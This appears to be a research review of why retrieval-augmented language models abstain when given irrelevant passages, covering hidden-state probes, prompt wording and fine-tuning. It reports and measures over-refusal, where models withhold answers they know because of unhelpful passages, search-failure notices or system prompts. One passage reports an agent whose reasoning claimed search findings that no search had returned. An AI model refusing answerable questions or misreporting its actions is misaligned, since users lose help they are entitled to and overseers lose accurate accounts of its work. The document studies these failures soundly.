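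Yeh and Li report that base models abstain less than 20% of the time, which holds for most groups of questions but not all. Base Gemma abstained on 20.8% of the hard StrategyQA questions when given a random passage, and on 35.8% of the hard Natural Questions items. Base models abstain mostly where it is reasonable to do so. On TriviaQA, a random passage led base Gemma to abstain on 19% of the hard questions and 3.8% of the easy ones. The tuned version no longer distinguished between hard and easy questions in this way.

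Distracting passages caused fewer abstentions than random ones and many more wrong answers, as in other studies. Error rates can be misleading here because they fall when a model abstains more. On hard TriviaQA questions, tuned Gemma gave wrong answers 27.8% of the time with a relevant passage and 25.1% with a distracting one. Yeh and Li suggest that when a model's own knowledge is weak, that knowledge may compete with the evidence in a relevant passage. A simpler reason for the lower figure is that Gemma abstained on 74.2% of these questions when given a distracting passage, and it got almost all of the rest wrong.

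### How far the hidden states moved

A hidden state in models of this size contains thousands of numbers, so Yeh and Li used principal component analysis (PCA) to summarise the differences. PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. Plotting each state along those two directions gives a flat map. In the maps of the final layer, prompts with relevant passages lay close to prompts without a passage, and prompts with random passages lay far from them. This shift was largely absent in the base models.

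A flat map discards most of the numbers, so Yeh and Li also calculated the cosine similarity between the state with a passage, a, and the state without one, b:

cosine similarity = a · b ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Abstention was more common when the similarity was low.

Finally, they trained probes to tell two kinds of prompt apart. They used PCA to reduce each state to 16 numbers, scaled it to length 1 and trained a linear classifier on 80% of the examples. Such a classifier places a flat boundary, w · x + b = 0, between the two groups. On the remaining examples, Yeh and Li recorded how often the classifier was right and how far the states lay from the boundary:

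average distance = the mean of |w · x + b| ÷ ‖w‖ over the test examples.

Since every state has length 1, two tight clusters that point in opposite directions, with the boundary midway, would give a distance of 1. The results for TriviaQA were:

| Prompts compared | Layer | Probe accuracy | Distance, Gemma 3 | Distance, Llama 4 | Distance, Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage and random passage | Final | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
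| No passage and relevant passage | Final | Close to 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Relevant passage, alone and with distracting ones | Final | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Relevant passage and random passage | Early | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| No passage and relevant passage | Middle | Close to 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The evidence that random passages have a special effect is the distance between hidden states with and without a passage. In the final layer, this distance is roughly twice as large for random passages as for relevant ones. Probe accuracy alone doesn't support the claim. A probe can tell prompts with a passage from prompts without one almost perfectly whether the passage is random or relevant, so it may simply detect that a passage is present.

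Yeh and Li describe distracting passages inconsistently. In the caption to their main map of the final layer, they group passages by similarity to the question and say that states with similar passages stay "close to the no-document baseline". Distracting passages are similar to the question by definition, so their states should be close too. Later, they cite the same map as showing that "distracting or random documents alone cause large representation drift". None of their probes includes a distracting passage on its own, so they have no measured distance that would show which description is right.

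It matters whether distracting and relevant passages produce similar hidden states, because tuned Gemma abstained on 61.8% of easy TriviaQA questions when given a distracting passage and on 3.1% when given a relevant one. If the states are similar, a model can go from answering to abstaining with only a small shift in them. If distracting passages also cause a large shift, then the shift tracks abstention more closely, but it is harder to interpret as a sign of clearly unrelated text.

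How far the hidden states move is also a poor measure of how much a passage influences the answer. By definition, Gemma got none of its hard questions right without a passage. With a relevant passage, it answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly, yet the states moved relatively little. The small shift evidently mattered, since most of the answers changed from wrong to right, although Yeh and Li take it as a sign that retrieval has limited impact on hard questions.

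They also describe relevant passages as confirming what the model already knows. They tested this on questions that a model answered correctly both with and without the passage. If the passage confirms the answer, the model should assign a higher probability to its own words when the passage is present. All three models did so on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, but on Natural Questions and PopQA only one of the six comparisons showed a significant increase, so the evidence for confirmation is mixed.

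### Why an abstention requires a final-layer shift

The model computes the first word of its reply directly from the final-layer state at the last prompt token. A simplified model shows what follows from this. Suppose that the reply can begin with only two words, "Jimi" or "The", and that the final-layer state has only two numbers. The first number is the score for "Jimi" and the second is the score for "The". The model converts them to probabilities in the usual way:

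probability of "Jimi" = e^(score for "Jimi") ÷ (e^(score for "Jimi") + e^(score for "The")).

Without a passage, let the state be (3, 1). "Jimi" then has a probability of 88%, and the model gives the right answer. With the Beatty passage in the prompt, the model replies "The passage does not mention this." For "The" to become more likely than "Jimi", the second number has to exceed the first. The nearest point where the two scores are equal is (2, 2), so the state must move by more than 1.4, the distance from (3, 1) to (2, 2). If "The" now has a probability of 88%, the state might be (1, 3), which is 2.8 away from the original state and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

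This calculation doesn't depend on why the model is likely to start with "The". The model may have detected that the passage is useless, or it may be following an instruction in the prompt to answer only from the passage. An instruction to begin every reply with "The" would produce the same shift, even without a passage.

A real model has thousands of numbers in its state and a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens, but the reasoning is the same. Each token has a fixed vector u, and its score is u · h, where h is the final-layer state after a standard rescaling. The difference between the scores for two words is therefore

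score for "Jimi" − score for "The" = (u for "Jimi" − u for "The") · h.

The vectors u don't change from prompt to prompt, so if the difference goes from positive to negative, h must have changed. Leaving aside random choice between likely words, a different first word always means a different final-layer state.

The exception is when an answer and an abstention begin with the same word. A model could write "The" before choosing between "The guitarist was Jimi Hendrix" and "The passage does not mention this", and abstaining would then require no shift at the last prompt token.

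The argument also does not establish how large the shift must be. In the simplified model, moving from (3, 1) to (6, 4) leaves both probabilities unchanged, although the distance is 4.2, further than the state moved for the abstention. The size of a shift therefore does not determine how much the reply changes. Recognition of useless text is only one possible explanation for why random passages cause such large shifts in practice.

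Hidden states can shift even when there is no useless passage to recognise. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 factual questions, with no retrieved text, to Qwen3-1.7B. The model abstained on 147, all about events after its training data ended. Kazei mapped the hidden states with PCA, as Yeh and Li did. At layer 14, halfway through the model, abstentions and answers were mixed. By the last layer, the abstentions formed a separate cluster.

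Kazei also examined which words the cluster favoured. A probe separated upcoming abstentions from wrong answers, and the ten tokens that best matched its direction were all forms of the word "as". Nearly all of the abstentions began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so much of the final-layer probe's signal was the first word of the reply.

The same reasoning explains several of Yeh and Li's other results. A relevant passage about Hendrix leaves the answer to the guitar question unchanged, so the final state should resemble the one without a passage. The base models kept answering when given a random passage, so there was no reason to expect their final states to change much. The link between low cosine similarity and abstention is also expected if abstentions and answers begin with different words. In each case, the final-layer state adds little information beyond the counts of replies.

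### What the earlier layers add

The middle layers are more informative because the model still has many steps of computation left before it produces its first word. Yeh and Li mapped the hidden states of Llama 4 on TriviaQA at several depths. At layer 12, prompts with relevant, distracting and random passages overlapped. By layer 23, prompts with random passages had formed a separate cluster. Prompts with relevant and distracting passages remained mixed until about layer 35 and had not fully separated by the final layer.

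In the earlier layers, the hidden states for prompts without a passage were far from those for all prompts with one. After layer 35, the states for prompts with relevant passages moved towards those for prompts without a passage, and by layer 46 the two groups were close. Yeh and Li conclude that later layers favour the model's own knowledge over the passage. But the two groups could converge simply because the model is also preparing its first word in those layers, and that word is often the same with and without the passage.

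The cluster at layer 23 is the best evidence in the study for recognition. The random passages covered many subjects and came from the same collection as the other passages, so neither a shared subject nor a different source can explain the cluster. Their common feature was that they didn't fit the question. Llama 4 must therefore represent something about the relation between passage and question well before it begins to reply.

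It is less clear that Llama represents uselessness. Distracting passages are useless too, but at layer 23, prompts with distracting passages still overlapped with prompts whose passages contained the answer. Llama may have detected only a difference in subject. Yet it abstained on 39% of easy TriviaQA questions when given a distracting passage and 1.8% when given a relevant one, so those abstentions must depend on something that the layer-23 map doesn't show.

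For each probe, Kazei also trained simple classifiers that used only features of the question's text, such as its words and length, and credited the hidden state only with the accuracy it added beyond theirs. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for abstention beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points. Yeh and Li's experiment would benefit from a similar control, a classifier based only on how closely the passage resembles the question. If it separated random from relevant passages as well as the hidden states did, the hidden states would not be evidence of anything beyond a mismatch in subject.

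Yeh and Li also did not measure the separation at layer 23. They trained probes to distinguish relevant from random passages only in an early layer, where they expected and mostly found low accuracy. In the middle layers, they compared relevant passages with no passage. Comparing random with relevant passages in a middle layer would test recognition most directly, but the maps are the only evidence for that comparison.

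Even a clean separation wouldn't show that the model uses the information to abstain. Llama answered 38.7% of the easy TriviaQA questions correctly despite a random passage. If most prompts with random passages fell inside the layer-23 cluster, many prompts in the cluster led to correct answers. A simple check would be to compare, among prompts with random passages, the middle-layer states that preceded abstentions with those that preceded answers. Yeh and Li sort states by type of reply only for cosine similarity, which they calculate for the final layer.

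The middle layers may also encode whether the model will abstain. In Gemma 2 2B, another of the models Kazei tested, the probe for abstention worked best at layer 19 rather than in the final layer. A cluster of random-passage prompts might then reflect the coming abstention, whatever caused it. Base models could be used to check this because they seldom abstain. If random passages formed a separate cluster in the middle layers of a base model too, the cluster would probably reflect the mismatch itself. Yeh and Li mapped the layers of the base models, but they discuss only how the states for relevant passages approach the states without a passage.

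### One relevant passage among several

Search tools usually return several passages, so Yeh and Li also built prompts with one relevant passage and three useless ones in random order. The useless passages did much less harm in these prompts than on their own. Tuned Gemma answered 90.4% of the easy TriviaQA questions correctly with a relevant passage alone, 87.7% when the prompt also contained three random passages, and 82.6% when it contained three distracting ones. It answered 1.7% correctly with a random passage alone.

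The hidden states were similarly stable. In the final layer, those for prompts with the mixed passages were close to those for prompts with only the relevant one, and on TriviaQA a probe could barely tell whether distracting passages had been added to the relevant one. Yeh and Li don't discuss the exception, StrategyQA, where the probe's accuracy was 98% for Gemma and 93% for Llama, although the distances remained small.

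The protection was weaker on hard questions. Gemma's accuracy on hard Natural Questions items fell from 62.1% with the relevant passage alone to 48.6% with three random passages added and 47.8% with three distracting ones. When Yeh and Li supplied all 20 search results, Llama's accuracy on hard TriviaQA questions fell from 62.8% to 43.8%, while its accuracy on easy ones rose from 89.8% to 94.7%. Their description of performance as preserved is fair for most easy questions but too generous for many hard ones.

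In this experiment, three of the four passages in the random mixture were as unrelated to the question as the Beatty passage, but Gemma still answered. If it detected that those three were useless, that didn't make it abstain. A recognition signal that causes abstention would therefore have to concern the supplied text as a whole, for example whether an answer appears anywhere in it. Mismatched text seldom stopped the model from answering while the answer was available, as in Wen and colleagues' test with an added random paragraph.

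### How irrelevant text can shift the state without recognition

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, describe how irrelevant text can change the hidden state at the last prompt token without any judgement about whether the text is useful. They studied base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with short prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". They measured how adding a sentence before the prompt changed the score for "Berlin".

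In one example, "Computers are useful" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 2.3 reduces the odds of "Berlin" against any other word to about a tenth of what they were.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this effect to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones. A head divides a fixed total of attention among those positions, so when irrelevant text appears, some heads direct part of their attention to it and have less left for the question. The researchers measured separately what these heads took from the added sentence and what they took from the rest of the prompt. The added sentence's contribution made words related to computers more likely, but on average it had almost no direct effect on the score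 for the correct answer. That score fell because the heads carried over less from the question.

Other added texts in the same example had different effects. "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score for "Berlin" by 1.8, even though it doesn't contain the answer, perhaps because it shows what kind of word should follow. The word "Calculator", used as an example of meaningless text, lowered the score by only 0.2. In this example, neither the lack of an answer nor the strangeness of the text predicts how much the score falls. However, the added texts differ in length, and one example isn't enough to support a general conclusion.

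This loss of support probably does not explain the abstentions by itself. Base Gemma still answered 89.4% of its easy TriviaQA questions when given a random passage, so any loss of support seldom changed its answers. Weaker support for the right answer should also produce wrong answers, but tuned Gemma gave hardly any.

Weaker support for the answer could still contribute if tuning has taught a model to abstain whenever no answer has strong support. The Beatty passage would weaken "Jimi" a little, and the model would then abstain because of its tuning. The final-layer shift would look much the same as if the model had recognised the passage as useless. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to track the scores for answering and abstaining separately and see whether the answering score falls before the abstaining score rises.

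### The missing prompt

The instruction given with the passages could also explain much of the abstention. Yeh and Li print the prompts they used to judge replies and classify passages, but not the one that asked the models to answer. The guide to their published code names the script that generates the answers, generate_with_retrieval.py, but doesn't quote the prompt either. Neither the article nor the guide shows whether the models were allowed to answer from memory.

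*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt told a model to answer only from the supplied text. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Without passages, and under a different instruction, it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" when the search returned unhelpful ones.

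Tuned Gemma's abstention rate of 97.6% is close to that result. If the prompt told the model to rely on the passage, that instruction would explain the rate without a spontaneous reaction to useless text. The base models' low abstention rates would also fit, because base models follow instructions less reliably. Llama's results are harder to explain this way, because it answered 38.7% of the easy TriviaQA questions from memory. Either the prompt allowed such answers or Llama often failed to follow the instruction.

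An instruction to use only the passage makes no sense in a prompt without one, so the prompts with and without passages may also have had different instructions. Part of the measured shift in hidden states would then come from the difference in instructions. Prompts with relevant and random passages presumably had the same wording, so the instruction alone can't explain why their hidden states differ. It could still explain why models declined to answer when the passage didn't contain the answer.

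## What instruction tuning and prompt wording contribute

Researchers have tested whether abstention is a taught habit by changing models' training or instructions. Depending on the model, a short message has raised abstention to nearly 100% and extra training has cut it to zero. These results explain a lot about whether a model abstains, but much less about how it detects that the answer is missing.

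### Base and tuned models under one instruction

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small models. The prompt told each model to extract the answer from the supplied passages and added, "If none of the documents contain the answer, respond with NO-RES." Each question came with one to ten passages, which were ordinary search results from Wikipedia. When there was only one passage, it contained the answer for just 39% of the TriviaQA questions, so the prompt required NO-RES for the other 61%.

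The models often ignored the instruction to reply NO-RES when the answer wasn't in the retrieved text. When the single passage lacked the answer, the tuned Llama 2 replied NO-RES 30.23% of the time. The base version seldom did, and frequently gave the correct answer from memory instead. Cuconasu and colleagues note that some users would welcome this, but that it breaks the instruction.

They then deleted the sentence about NO-RES and kept the demand to extract the answer. These are the percentages of TriviaQA questions that the models answered correctly:

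| Model | No passage | One passage, told to use NO-RES | One passage, NO-RES not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 55.6 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 37.3 | 32.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 57.4 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 54.9 | 16.5 | 26.9 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 60.7 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 47.2 | 48.9 | 51.9 |
| Falcon 7B, base | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
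| Falcon 7B, tuned | 27.8 | 33.2 | 34.0 |

The figures for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 come from prompts in its usual chat format, because without that format it produced random text when given few passages. The prompts for the other tuned models did not use a chat format.

For Llama 2, deleting the sentence narrowed the tuned version's shortfall against the base version from 23 points to 11. The remaining gap may have nothing to do with useless passages, since the tuned version scored 18 points below the base version even with no passage in the prompt.

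Llama 3's results are harder to explain. Its two versions scored almost the same without a passage, but adding one search result lowered the tuned version's score by 38 points, and deleting the sentence recovered only 10 of them. The prompt still included the demand to extract the answer, which may account for some of the rest. The scores can't show whether the model abstained in its own words, copied a wrong answer or reached the 50-token limit before answering. Tuned models in chat format tended to write long replies. The base Llama 3 also lost 13 points, so a search result can lower accuracy in a model without instruction tuning.

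Mistral and Falcon hardly changed. Falcon rarely used NO-RES, which Cuconasu and colleagues attribute to its difficulty following instructions. Mistral, in chat format, answered NO-RES to 42.98% of the Natural Questions items whose single passage lacked the answer, yet deleting the NO-RES sentence raised its accuracy on that set only from 18.2% to 19.6%. Either Mistral had not learned most of those answers, or it followed the remaining instruction and extracted something wrong from the passage.

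The study's main result is that base models are on average 20% more accurate than tuned ones. Part of that lead comes from base models ignoring the instruction to abstain, because a model that abstains as told gets no credit for it. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness. The result is consistent with Yeh and Li's finding that base models mostly keep answering when given a random passage, but neither study separates a tuned model's tendency to abstain from its greater tendency to follow the prompt.

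### Permission to abstain

*UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test with Llama 3 70B, varying only whether the prompt permitted abstention. The test divided questions by whether the model knew the answer and whether the context supplied it, much as Sun and colleagues did. When Llama knew the answer but the context was uninformative, it abstained on 43.3% of questions if the prompt said that it could, and rarely if the prompt did not.

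All of those abstentions were over-refusals, since the model knew the answers. The useless text was present under both prompts, so it could not have caused the abstentions on its own. This model, at least, abstained only when the prompt's wording gave it that option.

Setiawan found almost the opposite with three small models, in a comparison of five versions of the task. The versions differed in what they added to the instruction to use only the supplied passages:

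- "No cue" gave no guidance about abstaining.
- "Permission" told the model to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.
- "Reasoning" asked it to work through whether the passages were sufficient before deciding.
- "Memory check" took the reply given with permission and compared it with one given without passages. If the model was confident of both and they conflicted, the system abstained.
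- "Passage check" used a separate model to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory.

The table shows how often the models answered. The range in the first column of figures covers the three models on two sets of questions, and the other columns are averages. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model abstained after two of the five passages became unhelpful, counting only questions it could answer correctly from relevant passages.

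| Version | Answered when the answer was missing (%) | Answered when one passage was false (%) | Abstained on questions it could answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0 to 26.7 | 58.2 | 2.2 |
| Permission | 0 to 1.0 | 41.6 | 8.7 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 37.8 | 11.5 |
| Memory check | 0 to 0.5 | 13.3 | 55.7 |
| Passage check | 0 to 0.9 | 14.0 | 51.4 |

The 26.7% figure is for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions. In the other five cases, the models answered less than 4% of the time when the answer was missing, even with no guidance about abstaining, so explicit permission to abstain was nearly redundant.

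The rest of the prompt probably explains why this differs from the results for Llama 3 70B. Setiawan's "no cue" version still restricted the models to the supplied text, and the reply form always offered "abstain". A model that may use only the Beatty passage, and has "abstain" as one of two choices, doesn't need to be told when to abstain. The restriction to the text can therefore have the same effect as explicit permission to abstain in another prompt.

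Permission to abstain also did harm when all the passages were relevant. The models then answered 91.7% of questions without a cue and 79.3% with permission. Of the 378 replies that changed from an answer to an abstention, 45.8% had been correct. The two checks did far more harm, because they discard an answer from a sound passage whenever the model remembers something different. None of these versions let a model name Hendrix from memory when the passages were useless, because even the checks used memory only as a reason to abstain.

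### A notice in place of the passages

A model might also abstain when there is no irrelevant text. Chandradevan and colleagues tested this with search agents, which are models that call a search tool, read the results and can search again. For 557 questions, they removed the articles with the answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, along with any other returned passage that contained the answer. The tool then returned either the best remaining passages or a short notice that began, "No reliable results were found for this query." The agents had no warning that the tool might do this.

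For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the notice raised average abstention from 23% to 97%. The researchers also tried a different approach, in which the tool returned the useless passages as usual but the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told the agent to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence. On the 257 questions from Natural Questions, the results were:

| Agent | Passages: abstained (%) | Passages: correct (%) | Notice: abstained (%) | Notice: correct (%) | Passages and instruction: abstained (%) | Passages and instruction: correct (%) |
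|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 4.3 | 90.7 | 1.9 | 19.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 5.8 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 17.1 | 24.9 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 1.6 | 36.6 | 11.3 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 41.6 | 2.7 | 46.3 | 21.4 | 22.2 |

The correct answers in this table must have come from memory, since no passage contained them. Qwen3-32B answered 5.8% of the questions correctly with useless passages and none when a notice that the search had failed replaced the passages. Those lost answers are over-refusals, so the notice can cause over-refusal even without unrelated passages in the prompt.

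The irrelevant passages made the Qwen models more willing to answer. Across all the agents, 65% of the answers given without supporting evidence copied a phrase from one of these passages. The passages were the closest matches left in the index, so they were more like the programme notes about Monterey than like the Beatty passage. A low-confidence warning above such passages had little effect. Haiku abstained on 17.5% of the Natural Questions items with the warning and 15.6% without it.

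Other wordings worked much better. When the tool returned a bare "no result" code or an empty list, Haiku abstained on 25.3% of the same questions. The full notice raised this to 34.2%, and adding a sentence that suggested a new search or the answer "unknown" raised it to 69.6%. The questions and the missing evidence were the same in each case, so the wording must have caused the extra abstentions.

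Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, almost never abstained after a useless search, with or without the notice, and often answered from memory. Whatever their training, it has not taught them to abstain when the retrieved text doesn't help. With the notice, Opus answered 46.3% of the Natural Questions items correctly, but another 46.3% of its replies were scored as wrong or hedged. The scoring looked for exact matches with listed answers, so the true share of wrong answers is probably lower.

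The system prompt raised Opus's abstentions by 21 percentage points and lowered its correct answers by 19, while its wrong or hedged answers fell by only 2. Most of the extra abstentions therefore seem to have replaced correct answers. On the 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, abstentions rose by 18 points and correct answers fell by 12. This is good evidence that an instruction can cause over-refusal in a recent, capable model that would otherwise answer.

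### Training that changes the habit

Prompts can only draw on what a model has already learned in training. Zhou and colleagues measured how much the original Qwen-2.5-7B over-refused, then changed the training. To judge what the model knew, they asked it each question without passages and examined 16 varied replies along with its single most likely reply. They sorted the questions into four levels of knowledge and counted those in the top two as questions the model should answer.

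The researchers used passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it, which made them harder than random ones. They found these passages by searching by meaning and by shared words, then reranking the results. For the guitar question, the model would have received ten texts like the Monterey programme notes. The results measure the effect of distracting passages, and random ones might have caused more abstention.

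With ten unhelpful passages, Qwen abstained on 35.5% of the questions it should have answered. It abstained on none of them when it had no passages or when one of the ten was helpful. Wrong answers also rose, from 21.7% of these questions without passages to 50.0% with ten unhelpful ones. In the wider set of tests, which included Llama models on English questions, unhelpful passages increased abstention at all four levels of knowledge.

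Zhou and colleagues then trained the model further in two ways. R-tuning, short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, starts by finding questions that the model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In-context fine-tuning puts passages into the training prompts, so the model practises on the kind of input it will meet later. The researchers made four variants of it from the same questions:

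- The "unhelpful" variant saw only unhelpful passages. The target reply was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise.
- The "helpful" variant saw only helpful passages, and the target was always the correct answer.
- The "mixed" variant saw helpful and unhelpful passages together, again with the correct answer as the only target.
- The "combined" variant trained on the examples from both the "unhelpful" and the "mixed" variants.

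In the next table, the first four numeric columns cover only questions that the model should answer. Overall accuracy covers all questions and counts correct answers and proper abstentions.

| Version | No passages: abstained (%) | Ten unhelpful: abstained (%) | Ten unhelpful: wrong (%) | One helpful, nine unhelpful: abstained (%) | Ten unhelpful: overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 35.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
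| R-tuning | 10.5 | 67.8 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 45.7 |
| Unhelpful | 3.9 | 27.0 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 62.0 |
| Helpful | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Mixed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| Combined | 0.0 | 2.0 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 46.0 |

The "helpful" and "mixed" variants never abstained. With ten unhelpful passages, the "mixed" variant correctly answered 69.1% of the questions it should answer, compared with 75.7% without passages. The original model answered fewer than one in five. Since a model with much the same knowledge could still produce the answers, the unhelpful passages had evidently not made them inaccessible.

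Model variants trained always to answer show that over-refusal is a trained response that further training can remove. They don't show that obedience to the passages caused the original abstentions, because such training would suppress abstention whatever its cause. These variants also answer when they haven't learned the answer and have no evidence for it, which is why their overall accuracy stays low.

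The "unhelpful" variant is more informative because it was trained to answer questions whose answers it knew, despite useless passages, and to abstain on the rest. With ten unhelpful passages, it had the best overall accuracy but still over-refused 27.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% without passages. Training had already made prompts full of unhelpful passages familiar to it. If unfamiliar input were the main cause of over-refusal, this training should have reduced it more.

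Even when one passage was helpful, the same variant abstained on 17.1% of the questions it should have answered. Its overall accuracy in that test was 78.7%, compared with 86.3% for the original model. Zhou and colleagues explain that it had learned to rely on its own knowledge and so ignored useful evidence. Every trained version did worse than the original in this test, so training a model not to over-refuse may reduce the benefit of retrieval.

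Training with rewards can remove abstention even more thoroughly. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had trained to search. The training rewarded answers that matched the correct one and never rewarded "unknown". The model abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the search tool returned a notice that it had found nothing. The notice mainly made the model search more often before answering. In 72% of the cases where it then answered wrongly, its written reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, it once wrote "I found out that" after four notices in a row.

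Kim and colleagues tried to train models for all the situations at once. Their 4,000 training examples cover questions where the model's knowledge and the context conflict, where only one of them supplies the answer, and where neither does. Some of the useless contexts were random passages, so the training includes the pairing of the guitar question with the Beatty passage. Models trained on the full range were more reliable than models trained on part of it. This fits the results for the "unhelpful" variant, which did well in the situation it was trained on and less well in others.

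### Asking the question with and without passages

Instead of relying on training alone, Zhou and colleagues built a remedy that checks the model's memory before it trusts an abstention. It depends on a measure of uncertainty. One simple measure starts from agreement among repeated replies:

agreement = number of replies that give the most common answer ÷ number of replies.

If 15 of 16 replies name Hendrix, agreement is about 0.94 and uncertainty is low. The system estimates uncertainty twice, once with the question alone and once with the passages added, and calculates

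change in uncertainty = uncertainty with passages − uncertainty without passages.

In the first stage, the system uses the model's uncertainty without passages to judge whether the model knows the answer, and uses the change in uncertainty when passages are added to judge what they contribute. A sharp fall suggests that the passages supply the answer. The system can then answer with or without the passages. It moves to the second stage only if neither the model's knowledge nor the passages seem adequate, and there it abstains if uncertainty is above a further threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying many values on separate questions.

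One test used ten unhelpful passages to compare the two-stage system with a simpler one that abstained whenever uncertainty was high. On the original Qwen model, the simpler system over-refused 77.0% of the time and had an overall accuracy of 43.7%, while the two-stage system over-refused 28.2% of the time and had an overall accuracy of 52.3%. The two-stage system worked best with the "unhelpful" variant, reaching 72.9% overall accuracy with 17.6% over-refusal.

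The simple system's 77.0% shows the problem with treating inconsistent answers as a sign of ignorance. Unhelpful passages make the model's answers less consistent, so such a rule will reject many questions that the model can answer. Checking consistency without the passages avoids many of these rejections, but the model has to generate many more replies for each question. The published comparison covers only the case where every passage is unhelpful.

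### How much obedience explains

How strongly a model is trained or prompted to follow the passage probably explains most of the difference between models that abstain when given useless text and models that don't. In the following cases, the models could either answer or abstain, and the wording determined which they did. Llama 3 70B rarely abstained on questions it knew until the prompt allowed it. Opus 5.5 began to withhold correct answers when the system prompt included a request for supporting evidence. The Qwen3 models abstained almost every time when a notice replaced the passages.

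"Instruction tuning" is too broad a name for the cause. Opus 5.5, Search-R1 and the tuned Gemma 3 have all had training beyond text prediction, but Opus and Search-R1 almost never abstained after a useless search, while Gemma abstained nearly every time Yeh and Li gave it a random passage. Abstention depends on which replies the training rewarded and how the prompt describes the task. Without knowing Yeh and Li's prompt, we can't tell how much each contributed to Gemma's abstentions.

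These experiments also do not exactly cover Yeh and Li's case. Most of them used search results that resembled the question. *UniKnow*, the only one that certainly included random passages, does not compare base models with tuned ones. A full test would give random passages to the base and tuned versions of a model, with and without permission to abstain, and count abstentions on questions that each version can answer without passages.

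A model that follows instructions still needs a way to tell that the answer is missing. A notice from the tool states this plainly, but when the tool returns a passage, the model has to work it out itself. The response it learned in training may then rely on features that the base model already had.

R-tuning suggests that a model can abstain without judging the passage. Its training examples taught the model to abstain on questions it couldn't answer, regardless of what any passage contained. Over-refusal then rose from 35.5% to 67.8% with ten unhelpful passages, but only from zero to 10.5% without passages. A habit of abstaining when unsure would predict this difference if useless passages make the model less sure of what it knows, whereas a rule such as "abstain if the passage lacks the answer" would not. Kukreja and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text weakens support for the correct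 answer raises this possibility. The original Qwen model may also have abstained because it was unsure, or because it recognised that the answer was missing, and its replies look the same in both cases.

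## Signals that can be read before the answer begins

Researchers can't tell recognition from uncertainty by reading a model's replies, so they have looked inside models for a signal that comes before the abstention. "Before" can mean three things here, and each needs different evidence.

- The signal may appear before the first word of the reply. A probe that reads it from the prompt's hidden states is enough to show this. The bar is low, because a probe on the final layer may simply be reading the word that is about to appear, as Kazei's largely did.
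- The signal may appear in an earlier layer than the decision to abstain. Showing this takes two measurements in the same model: the layer where a probe can first read the signal, and the layer where the model begins to favour abstaining.
- The signal may cause the abstention. No probe can show this, however early the layer it reads. It takes an intervention: cancelling the signal should make the model answer again, and a random change of the same size should not.

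Yeh and Li found that prompts with random passages cluster together halfway through Llama 4, before the model writes its first word. They did not measure where Llama begins to favour abstaining, so it is unclear whether the cluster forms before the decision to abstain.

### Probes for a missing answer

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model has information indicating that a passage lacks the answer even when it invents one. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion weights on SQuAD2, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. The unanswerable questions came with passages that were closely related but lacked the answer. For Natural Questions, the researchers chose the paragraph from the same article that was closest in meaning to the question, excluding the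 one annotators had marked as the source of the answer.

The researchers trained a linear probe on 800 examples to detect unanswerable questions from the final-layer state that produces the model's first word. They scored both the probe and the model's replies by F1, which is high only if a method catches most unanswerable questions and seldom flags answerable ones. With an ordinary prompt, Flan-T5's replies scored 37.3 out of 100 on SQuAD2, while the probe scored 89.9. When the researchers added a hint that some questions might be unanswerable, the replies' score rose to 91.5 and the probe's barely changed, at 89.4. On Natural Questions, the hint raised the replies' score from 5.7 to 85.6, and the probe's score again barely changed.

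So the hint changed how Flan-T5 used the information much more than it changed the information itself. This fits the evidence that a prompt's wording often determines whether a model abstains. The probe also wasn't merely detecting the first word of an abstention, since the model seldom abstained without the hint.

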